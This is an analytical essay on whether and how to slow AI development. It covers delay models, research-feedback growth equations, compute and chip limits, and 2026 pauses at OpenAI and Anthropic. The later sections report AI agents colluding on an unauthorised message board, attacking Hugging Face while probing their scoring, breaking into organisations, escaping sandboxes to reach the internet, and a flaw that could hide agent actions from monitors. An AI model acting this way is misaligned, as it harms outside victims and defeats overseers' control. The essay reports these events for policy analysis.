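Delay can be a bad idea even if it produces a lot of safety research. About 62 million people die every year, and Bostrom argues that safe superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing disease and ageing. In his simplest model, people live another 40 years on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it. Launching immediately then raises average life expectancy unless the chance of killing everybody is above 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. This threshold comes from comparing launching now with never launching, so it isn't an argument against waiting until the risk is lower.

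Bostrom's later models address how long to wait before launch. If the risk is 20%, launching now gives people an average of 0.8 × 1,400, or 1,120, more years of life. Bostrom assumes that one in 40 people die each year until launch. At that rate, a year's wait has to lower the risk by about two percentage points to be worth it. But a constant rate overstates how many people would die during a short delay, because most people's deaths are still decades away. At the actual death rate of about 0.75% a year, the risk has to fall by only about half a point.

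The answer also depends on whose interests count. Someone old or seriously ill may not survive a five-year delay, while a healthy 25-year-old loses little by waiting. Bostrom notes that even very long delays can be right in principle if future generations count too.

Other dangers continue during a delay. Existing AI systems might help somebody make a biological weapon, and the more advanced systems being delayed might have provided a defence. A pause that exempts national security would move AI work towards the military, where outsiders can see less of it. These harms are hard to include in the calculation, but they all grow with the length of the delay, while the safety gains in Bostrom's model come mostly in the first year or two of a late pause.

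### Greenblatt's five plans

Researcher-months matter only if they reduce the risk, and few people have tried to estimate how much they reduce it. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sets out how much safety work might happen at different levels of political will.

| Plan | Who acts | What safety work gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | Countries cooperating closely | About ten years and a slow, controlled takeoff |
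| B | The US government | A lead of one to three years |
| C | The leading AI company | The company's own lead of two to nine months |
| D | A small team inside a company | A limited share of the compute |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost nothing |

Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at about 7% under plan A and about 75% under plan E. The difference is 68 percentage points over four steps, so moving up one plan lowers the risk by 17 points on average, though the steps may not be equal.

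The 68 points average almost seven a year over plan A's ten years, far more than the half-point or two points that a year's delay has to achieve in the calculation above. But governments and companies also care about safety to different degrees in plans A and E, so time doesn't account for the whole difference. The early years probably also reduce the risk more than the later ones. Once the risk is near 7%, one more year would have to remove about two of the remaining seven points to be worthwhile at Bostrom's constant death rate.

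Greenblatt concludes that most effort should go into plans C and D, even though the gap between plans A and E seems to favor political work, because he considers how likely each level of political will is as well as how dangerous it would be. As an invented example, if there is a 5% chance of the cooperation that plan A requires, even perfect safety work for that case could lower the overall risk by only 0.05 × 7, or 0.35 percentage points. If there is a 70% chance of ending up with plan C or D, safety work that lowers the risk in those cases by half a point lowers the overall risk by the same amount.

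A similar test applies to campaigning for plan A. Moving the world from plan C to plan A might lower the risk by tens of percentage points, but one campaigner's share of that is tiny if success needs the agreement of rival governments. Plans C and D depend on the staff and leaders of a few companies. In plan C, the leading company uses its lead to work on safety and aims to hand that work over to reasonably trustworthy AI systems as quickly as possible, even if the handover is rough. This involves a delay of up to nine months, so Greenblatt favours both technical work and the kind of delay that a single company can decide on.

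All of these risk figures, including the 7% and the 75%, are one researcher's judgement and not experimental results. They date from October 2025, before the incidents and resignations of 2026. In the autumn of 2026, Zvi cited a national poll in which nearly eight in ten Americans wanted to slow or stop AI development, but Shor ranked AI only 22nd of 39 issues in importance to voters. If political will keeps rising, plans A and B deserve more weight than they did when Greenblatt wrote, and the case for political work gets stronger.

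### Which timelines to plan for

The value of other work depends on when dangerous AI arrives, so delay changes that value. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares leverage across worlds in which AI can do all AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Leverage here means how much good the same effort does in each world, regardless of how likely that world is.

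People who expect AI soon often say that short timelines deserve the most effort because the risk of takeover is higher and fewer people are working on it. Forethought points out that the value of preventing a takeover also depends on how good the future would be without one, so it multiplies the reduction in takeover risk by the value of that future. The two authors each estimated the future's value by multiplying the probabilities of avoiding an extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, putting people with good enough values in charge, and avoiding later failures of moral reflection or bargaining. One author's figures for 2027 are 0.76 × 0.97 × 0.57 × 0.50, or 0.21, and the product for 2035 is 0.27.

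This is the source of the estimate in section one that the future is worth 30–50% more on medium timelines than on short ones. Lowering takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 world would do as much good as lowering it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 world. In the comparison with long timelines, the same author's factors for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, not the 0.14 given, so medium timelines come out about 75% better than long ones, not 93%.

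Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policy specialists who can start immediately should probably focus on short timelines, because skilled people would be scarcer than money. Donors have more reason to focus on longer timelines. Tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend well in a year or two, and by 2035 donors might be able to pay for large numbers of AI researchers that people can control. The effective altruism community, which has funded much of this work, has grown by about 10–25% a year, and eight more years at those rates would multiply its resources by between two and six. For work on other problems, such as preventing coups, Forethought tentatively favours timelines of more than ten years, because civilisation is then more likely to survive long enough for the work to matter.

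These conclusions suggest a division of labour. An alignment researcher with years of experience has a strong reason to keep doing research in case AI arrives soon. A donor, or a student who would need five years of training, gives up less by working on things that take longer to produce results, such as building expertise in government or an AI safety field in China.

A successful campaign for delay wouldn't necessarily produce Forethought's 2035 world. Takeoff is probably slower in that world because AI turned out to be harder to improve. If a treaty held back AI that was easy to improve until 2035, takeoff might still be fast. Forethought also warns that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have put short timelines first.

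### Evidence that would settle the comparison

L is the most important quantity, and the best evidence about it would be a record of attempts to slow AI companies down, including the failures. Each entry would need estimates of how many people worked on the attempt, how long it held a company back, and how much of the delay remained once rivals had moved ahead. Even a rough list would show whether typical leverage is closer to 1 or to 100.

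Better head counts and figures for how much compute goes to safety would also help, but only the companies have them. Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* relied on public sources, using an AI model to classify the titles of 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers. The share about safety appeared to be rising at OpenAI and falling at Anthropic. But the search missed a separate website where Anthropic publishes much of its alignment work, and one commenter noted that companies rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable. A company could make its safety share look larger by keeping more of its other work secret.

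Companies could also test whether later months of delay are worth more. After training each model, they could record how its failure rates change during each week of safety work before release. If most of the improvement comes in the first few weeks, Bostrom's assumption of rapid early progress becomes more plausible, and a short pause before each launch would be worth more than a long one now. If failure rates are still falling steadily at release, longer pauses would be worth asking for.

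## Which inputs set takeoff speed, and what limits on them would do

A campaign to delay AI has to hold back the compute or the software that developers need. Software here includes training methods, data and the tools that turn a model into an agent. Developers use compute to train models for release, to run experiments, and to run finished models, some of which now do research. Better software comes from human researchers and, increasingly, from those models.

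These inputs have grown at very different speeds. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that the compute in the largest training runs grows about 4.5-fold a year, while better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year. It also estimates that companies could run 25 times as many copies of a near-frontier model each year as the year before, because running one gets ten times cheaper and the stock of chips grows 2.5-fold. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year.

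When AI systems do AI research, a feedback loop forms. Better software lets the same chips run more and better AI researchers, which then improve the software further. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) call this loop a "software intelligence explosion" if it keeps accelerating without added hardware.

### The growth equation

Most models of the loop adapt an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research produces new ideas:

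growth rate of A = θ × R^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of software, meaning how much developers get out of each unit of compute, and R is research effort. The constant θ scales the rate of progress. λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. If λ is 0.5, doubling the effort speeds up progress by only 41%. β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find.

While humans do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does the research, R grows with A. If R equals A, the growth rate becomes θ × A^(λ−β), which rises over time if λ/β is greater than 1. This ratio, called the returns to research, is the number of times software doubles when total research effort to date doubles.

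Suppose λ is 1 and β is 0.8, so λ/β is 1.25. A and research effort R both start at 1, and A doubles ten times to reach 1,024. With full feedback, this takes 5 × (1 − 1,024^−0.2)/θ, or 3.75/θ, and each doubling takes about 87% as long as the one before. Halving research effort throughout halves the growth rate at every level of A, so the ten doublings take twice as long, 7.5/θ. If research effort stays at 1, they take 1.25 × (1,024^0.8 − 1)/θ, or about 319/θ, and each doubling takes 74% longer than the one before.

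If θ is 1 per year, software initially improves at a rate of about 2.7-fold a year, close to MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate. The process then takes less than four years with full feedback, seven and a half years with half the effort, and three centuries with constant effort. The table also includes a case in which β is 1.25 and the feedback loop is too weak for progress to accelerate.

| Research effort | Time for ten doublings if β = 0.8 | Time if β = 1.25 |
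|---|---|---|
| Grows with software | 3.75/θ | 19/θ |
| Grows with software, but at half the level | 7.5/θ | 37/θ |
| Stays at its starting level | 319/θ | 4,633/θ |

In this model, better software lets AI do more research, which improves the software again. Limits that break this loop slow progress far more than limits that only scale it down, whether or not progress accelerates. Freezing the number of chips doesn't break the loop, because the same chips do more research each time the software improves. To keep research effort constant, a regulator would have to halve the chips available to AI researchers every time software efficiency doubled, or stop AI from doing some of the work at all.

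### Compute bottlenecks

Most importantly, the equation leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments. A million AI researchers with one small data centre would spend most of their time waiting for results. Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimate in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that OpenAI spends about two thirds of its research budget on compute and one third on people. If these shares measure how much each input matters, research effort is E^(2/3) × L^(1/3), where E is compute for experiments and L is labour, human or AI.

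If compute for experiments is fixed, a thousandfold increase in labour raises research effort only tenfold. This divides the returns to research by three, from 1.25 to 0.42 in the example, and ten doublings take 52/θ instead of 3.75/θ. Halving the compute for experiments would increase that time to 83/θ, while halving the number of AI researchers would increase it only to 66/θ. A regulator who expects such a bottleneck should therefore pay more attention to compute for experiments than to the number of AI researchers.

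Nobody knows how much a shortage of compute would slow AI research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, got opposite answers from two models. In their baseline model, compute and labour are strong substitutes, so extra AI researchers can largely make up for a lack of compute. In the second, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, they are strong complements, so extra researchers add little without extra compute. Their data on compute and wages were limited.

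Eth and Davidson describe several ways around the bottleneck. AI researchers could remove bugs before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the result is clear, or learn from much smaller models. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Developers could also shorten training, which otherwise takes months. If training became 30 times as efficient, they could make each run a third as long and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a more capable model. Eth and Davidson expect training time to delay an explosion, but probably not to prevent it.

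AI may also speed up only some kinds of research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how this can produce a short spurt of progress. Suppose training needs two processes that each take half the compute, and AI improves one of them until it needs almost no compute. Efficiency roughly doubles, but then progress stalls until somebody improves the other process. AI may also improve quickly at coding and mathematics, where it can check its own answers, without improving as much at other work.

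### Estimates of the returns to research

Eth and Davidson collected estimates of returns in several fields of software. The median for computer vision was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. The estimate for computer chess was 0.8, and for programs that solve certain logic problems it was 3.5. After allowing for improvements that these figures leave out, they guessed that returns for AI software as a whole were between 1 and 4. They lowered this to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with fixed hardware, because past researchers had ever more compute. MacAskill and Moorhouse likewise put the chance of an accelerating software loop at roughly even.

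Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of the returns were above 1 when they measured research effort by the number of published papers. They also tried a method based on OpenAI's spending and staff. In natural logarithms, they put annual growth at 1.1 for software, 1.3 for compute and 0.85 for staff. Weighting compute by two thirds and staff by one third gives input growth of 1.15, so the returns are 1.1/1.15, or about 0.96. Dividing by three for the compute bottleneck leaves 0.32, far too low for an explosion.

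All these estimates rest on weak data. Counting papers about language misses ideas borrowed from elsewhere, such as a technique from computer vision that is now standard in language models. OpenAI's figures leave out academic research that its staff build on. Estimates of software progress range from about threefold to tenfold a year, so if inputs triple every year, returns could be anywhere from 1 to 2.1. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) warns that such estimates can be highly uncertain or unreliable even in better-studied fields. One reader of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) complained that half the inputs to one of its key estimates came from asking five lab employees to guess.

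*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) distinguishes capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of research AI does per unit of compute on those tasks. The standard equation combines the two. Neither is enough on its own, because work that only humans can do eventually limits progress if only efficiency improves, and a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks if only capability does.

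How much the tasks left to humans limit research output depends on how easily more work on one task can make up for less on another. At the level of substitutability Tadepalli uses, AI that can do half of all research tasks can raise output at most sixfold, however many copies run. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the maximum is about 370-fold.

An explosion requires the returns on both capability and efficiency to exceed 1. Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, but both 95% ranges extend below 1 (0.60–8.22 and 0.45–2.52). An explosion occurred in 49% of all simulations, in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. These odds are probably too high for a world with fixed hardware, because the model leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments.

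### How much better algorithms depend on bigger computers

If better algorithms work mainly on bigger computers, limiting compute also limits the benefit of research. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Gundlach and colleagues suggesting that algorithms for the main phase of training improved by about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. Over five years, those rates would compound to about an eightfold gain at small scale and nearly a hundredfold gain at the frontier.

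Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of compute and algorithmic quality. With compute fixed at 100, raising algorithmic quality from 10 to 100 increases capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising it further has no effect unless compute also increases. In this example, a compute limit would stop an intelligence explosion however good the AI researchers were.

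But past researchers may have found algorithms that suit large computers because they expected to have such computers. AI researchers with a fixed amount of compute would have a strong incentive to look for algorithms that use it better. The historical figures are therefore not enough to determine how fast software would improve under a permanent cap.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how slower compute growth would affect AI progress if compute were the only bottleneck. It measures progress by METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that AI can complete half the time. In this model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. A time horizon that had been doubling every four months would then double every eight, so five more doublings would take 40 months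 instead of 20.

Whitfill and colleagues then applied the model to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI that succeeds at month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. For AI that succeeds 80% of the time, the delay is seven years. These dates are probably too late, because the forecast started from a seven-month doubling time for the length of tasks AI can do, and some later measurements are nearer four months. The model also rules out a software explosion by assuming that only compute for experiments improves algorithms. The delay is therefore what a slowdown might achieve if AI researchers can't work around the compute bottleneck.

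### Whether the loop is already running

By 2026, AI was doing a substantial amount of AI research. In its index of research automation, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of this work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February, though Anthropic's own models made the ratings. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report from OpenAI that the share of its research compute running AI coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months, and an Anthropic test in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than humans 64% of the time.

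Much less of this had shown up as faster progress. Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its pace. METR's October estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate is close to a doubling, but it covers only well-specified tasks. Under Tadepalli's formula, AI that could do only 26% of research tasks could raise output at most about 2.2-fold, which suggests why the effect might be modest. The comparison is loose because AI also helps with work it doesn't lead.

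Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether the loop could sustain itself. They measured AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Past data suggest that making software 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points. The researchers assume that returns to research are about 1, so for the loop to sustain itself, those 6.5 points would also have to multiply research effort by 2.7. Each point would therefore have to raise research effort by about 15%.

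Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff later said Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is too little for the loop to sustain itself. Even that is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate such gains and faster staff still have to wait for experiments. If labour accounts for only a third of research effort, the gain is about 3% per point.

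The gain per point could have risen recently, which the average would not show. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, it would have been 19% per point, enough to sustain the loop. Anthropic staff reported a roughly twelvefold gain by October 2026. That would average at least 15% per point only if their best internal model scored no more than about 18 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Opus 4.8 was already 16 points above 3.7 Sonnet. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably not yet self-sustaining but is getting stronger.

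AI agents can't yet keep turning more money into research progress. In a METR experiment, agents trying to speed up the training of a small language model found improvements cheaply at first, but made little further progress once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Human contributors kept finding improvements at roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. If future agents keep making progress as their budgets grow, the feedback loop in AI research will be much harder to stop by limiting human staff.

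### Restricting the supply of chips

Governments could limit chip production, tax chips, restrict exports or refuse permission for data centres. The United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands have the most influence, because American companies design the leading AI chips, Taiwanese companies manufacture them and a Dutch company builds the most advanced machines used to make them. Local authorities also have influence, and Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data-centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026 after local opposition.

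Companies could respond by smuggling chips, renting them abroad or buying large numbers of older ones. They could also move chips from serving customers to research. The hundredfold rise at OpenAI shows how quickly a company can change how it uses its research compute. A shortage might therefore raise prices for the public for some time before it slowed research at the richest labs.

The world's AI compute has recently doubled about every seven months. If half of it disappeared tomorrow and growth then resumed at the same rate, developers would lose only seven months. A lasting slowdown in growth would cause a longer delay. If compute grew 1.8-fold a year instead of 3.3-fold, it would take two years to grow as much as it otherwise would in one, and in Whitfill and colleagues' model, AI progress would also run at half speed. The delay would be shorter if AI researchers can keep improving software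 on the chips they already have.

### Capping training runs

A government could require a licence to train any model with more than a fixed amount of compute. To enforce this, it could make data-centre owners report large jobs and could cut off access to chips for developers who broke the rule. One country's cap would not bind developers abroad, so a worldwide limit would need an international agreement and a way to verify compliance.

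Developers could get around a cap on individual training runs by dividing training into several stages and claiming that each was a separate model. They could train a small model on a larger one's answers, or let an existing model think for longer. The cap would also leave most research compute available. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and that experiments took the rest.

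The time gained depends mostly on how fast algorithms improve under the cap. At MacAskill and Moorhouse's rates, training compute grows 4.5-fold in an ordinary year and algorithms become three times as efficient, a 13.5-fold gain in total. If the cap holds the largest training run at its current size, the same gain has to come entirely from better algorithms.

| Algorithmic improvement under the cap | Time to make a year's ordinary progress | Time gained |
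|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold a year | 6.4 years | 5.4 years |
| 3-fold a year | 2.4 years | 1.4 years |
| 10-fold a year | 1.1 years | Less than two months |

The cap could delay takeoff by years if better algorithms depend heavily on scale, but would cause almost no delay if AI researchers speed up algorithmic progress to tenfold a year. A regulator could lower the cap as algorithms improved, but would need to know what companies had discovered. Lifting the cap would also release any compute overhang that had built up.

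### Capping AI's role in AI research

Limiting how much AI research AI systems may do would affect takeoff speed more than limiting any other input in the growth equation. A company's managers could impose such a limit immediately by restricting which models staff use or how much compute AI agents get. A government could make it a condition of running a large data centre.

The details of this limit matter more than those of the others, because a fixed allowance of chips for AI researchers only scales the loop down, while a rule that humans must do certain tasks could break it. If AI may do only half of all research tasks, research output can reach only about six times what humans could achieve alone, according to Tadepalli's formula. In the earlier example, if R grew with A until it reached six and then stopped, ten doublings would take about 54/θ instead of 3.75/θ.

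Requiring humans to do certain research tasks slows AI research only if they really do those tasks and the tasks are essential. A researcher who approves an AI's experiment plan in ten seconds satisfies the rule without slowing the research. Companies could describe AI research as product development, since the same coding agent does both. Staff could also get help from a rival's model through an ordinary customer account. Inspectors would need records of what the agents did, as well as how many chips they used.

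Eth and Davidson suggest limiting the pace of software progress instead. Companies would promise not to let AI push it beyond some multiple of its recent pace, such as five times, until they had strong security, safeguards against AI sabotaging its successors, and outside approval for major decisions. This would avoid arguments about which tasks count as research. But it would require a reliable measure of software progress, and current estimates differ by more than a factor of three. A company could also exceed the limit before its measurements showed that it had.

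A limit that one company set for itself would delay takeoff by no more than the company's lead. A limit on every leading developer could delay it by years if AI labour were driving progress, but by very little if compute for experiments were already the bottleneck. Governments would also have to write the rules before the feedback loop of AI improving AI became strong. If automated researchers doubled the quality of their software every month, it would be 64 times better after the six months a regulator might spend drafting a limit.

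## What attempts to slow development have achieved

Companies can stop their own work far faster than a regulator can draft a limit. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused part of its work twice. These pauses are the best evidence so far on how tractable a slowdown is, because they involve the companies that campaigners most want to slow.

### The Hugging Face attack and the August pauses

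From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test scored them.

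OpenAI was slow to notice. Zvi points out in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that its models had access to such a board during months of training, and that OpenAI discovered this only after the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

OpenAI then paused some of its training and moved resources to safety, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the pause lasted two weeks and covered reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that was preparing its latest models for release. The company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Six days later, OpenAI began rolling out its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra.

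On 30 July Anthropic disclosed a similar problem. Its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it reported that it had halted external evaluations of hacking ability and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments (the simulated tasks on which models practise) for several weeks. It published this on 31 August and released a new model, Claude Fable 5.1, the next day.

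Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared that August to a yellow flag in Formula One, when drivers slow down behind a safety car and nobody may overtake. He admitted that the comparison was imperfect because the companies had no formal agreement. This matters because an AI company that slows down alone may lose its place, which the ban on overtaking prevents in a race.

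### OpenAI's September pause

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, along with other work that let them use tools. Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had also shelved the October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Shelving a release doesn't by itself stop a company from training its next model.

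During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents used unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own setup to escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

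So even a short pause can produce useful work. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites rely on. But the repairs only make it harder for agents to escape; they don't make agents less inclined to try. Outsiders have also confirmed only some of the problems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had found further weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

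### Anthropic's delay without an incident

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that no specific incident or concern prompted the decision, and that Amodei promised to extend the delay if he was not satisfied with safety progress by January.

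Anthropic used the time to strengthen its security and alignment work. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that dozens of technical staff had already moved to safety and security projects, mostly from teams that train and run models, and that more than 100 others were following. The company had fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It also held back the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei acknowledged that they would make up for part of the delay (UA.News, *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence*, 2026).

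Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait that long before using the model for research on making future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, 69 days later. Two weeks is about a fifth of that interval, while 60 to 90 days would take up nearly all of it or exceed it. But the previous model can still do research during the wait, so the company loses only the extra help the new model would have given.

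Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay, because outsiders saw neither the original November date nor the training schedule. In a filing of 26 October, before its stock market listing, the company had already told investors about a delay of more than a month. The critic accepts that something was probably delayed, since a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk. But Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* also notes that Amodei presented all these measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

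### A weaker promise and stronger models

In February 2026, nine months before this delay, Anthropic weakened its formal promise to pause. It dropped the pledge in its original Responsible Scaling Policy to stop developing more capable models if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors. According to a Fudan University summary of Anthropic's position in June, the company reasoned that a lab that stops alone falls behind without making the world much safer. Anthropic therefore wanted a joint, verifiable pause by leading labs in several countries.

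Anthropic then delayed its model without waiting for anyone else. Public commitments therefore seem to be a poor guide to what a company will do, as Rohin Shah argued, though here Anthropic did more than its critics had reason to expect.

Capabilities kept rising throughout. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from 150 in August 2025 to 167 in September 2026, or about 16 points a year, compared with a trend of 14 points a year since September 2024. The index is too coarse to show whether pauses as short as those in August had any effect. At 15 points a year, two weeks of progress is about 0.6 points, and two editions of Epoch's table differ by 0.4 points on the score of a single older model.

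METR found that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace on well-specified tasks. A company working at double speed does in six months what used to take a year, so a six-week delay offsets less than a quarter of the six months saved.

Other developers also carried on. In September, Google DeepMind had supported Amodei's call for a slower pace. But according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Google then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November and claimed that the last ranked first on an index of coding agents.

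### From a staff letter to a White House accord

The political campaign for a slowdown began before most of these pauses. In July, employees of AI companies published a letter asking the industry and governments to prepare to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow progress at the most advanced companies if safety required it. The same month, the AI Futures Project called for delaying superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the proposal, as saying it was worth recommending even though its audience would probably not listen.

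On 12 September, Amodei (2026), one of the people the letter addressed, took up its phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In 2023 he had thought a slowdown made little sense, because the models were too simple to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a large group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over much of the internet. He thought an extra year or two, spent on alignment, could greatly reduce the danger.

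Altman agreed the same day and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to admit outside evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, posted "Dario is right". Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Agreeing was easy, however, because none of them had to give a date or a limit. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, noted that other forces were still pushing for acceleration. Mark Zuckerberg implied on 15 September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, noting that Meta had already delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns.

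President Trump rejected guardrails for AI, saying the only one it needed was a strong and smart president. On 29 September he vowed never to "stifle" AI. The same day, he and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. None of these measures limits how fast a company may develop AI. The accord shows that a president who opposes guardrails can still endorse some safety measures, but it is weak evidence that he would endorse a slowdown.

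Companies have lobbied for both stricter and looser rules. In June, Anthropic promised substantial money to support its legislative proposals, which Amodei set out in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules in September. Zuckerberg urged the government to lower barriers for open models. Most Americans tell pollsters they want a slowdown, but few voters treat AI as a priority. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that states had so far led AI regulation, while calls for federal restrictions were growing.

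In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed that those restrictions could let regulators block the training or deployment of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, but he gave no values for the thresholds. On the same day, OpenAI proposed that companies should limit how much smarter than people AI becomes, and raise the limit as safety methods improve. Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* reports that OpenAI suggested measuring this partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Such a limit needs a measure that companies can't easily manipulate, and perplexity doesn't directly measure a model's ability to escape or deceive.

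Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". To separate these claims, Zvi asked him in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined. A verified agreement could change Amodei's mind if he objects only because China might continue. If he would object anyway, the disagreement is about how safe AI can be.

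Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected instead that the regulator would become a single point of failure, and that large companies with many lawyers would write the rules to keep out competitors. Amodei's proposal would exempt smaller companies, which addresses part of this objection, but a newcomer would still face the rules as soon as it caught up with the leaders.

### Why two earlier restraints held

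In 1974, leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. At the Asilomar conference in California the following year, they agreed to resume most of this work under safety rules. Grace notes that the resulting guidelines still prohibited some experiments. The moratorium was brief, the people who proposed it worked in the field, few companies yet had much to lose, and public funders could withhold money from anyone who ignored the rules.

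Human cloning and the genetic modification of babies are different because countries held back without an explicit agreement. A scientist in China who edited the genes of babies went to prison. Moral disgust and the threat of punishment explain much of this restraint. A rival country also gains little by going first, since even if cloning produced unusually able people, they would take decades to grow up.

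In the AI pauses, as at Asilomar, the people doing the work asked for restraint and ended it themselves after improving their precautions. But AI companies don't depend on a public funder who can cut them off. Anthropic, for example, raised $81 billion from its stock market listing eleven days before announcing its delay. An AI company can also benefit within months when a rival holds back. Companies will therefore find it harder to hold back for long without a law or agreement that binds their competitors.

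### Incidents, advocacy or low cost

Incidents explain the timing of OpenAI's pauses well. Each pause followed a serious containment failure, and the September pause ended once OpenAI had repaired the flaws it found. But by late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and it had paused training only twice. The comparison is rough because some of these cases were probably minor or came to light long afterwards, but most incidents evidently don't stop training.

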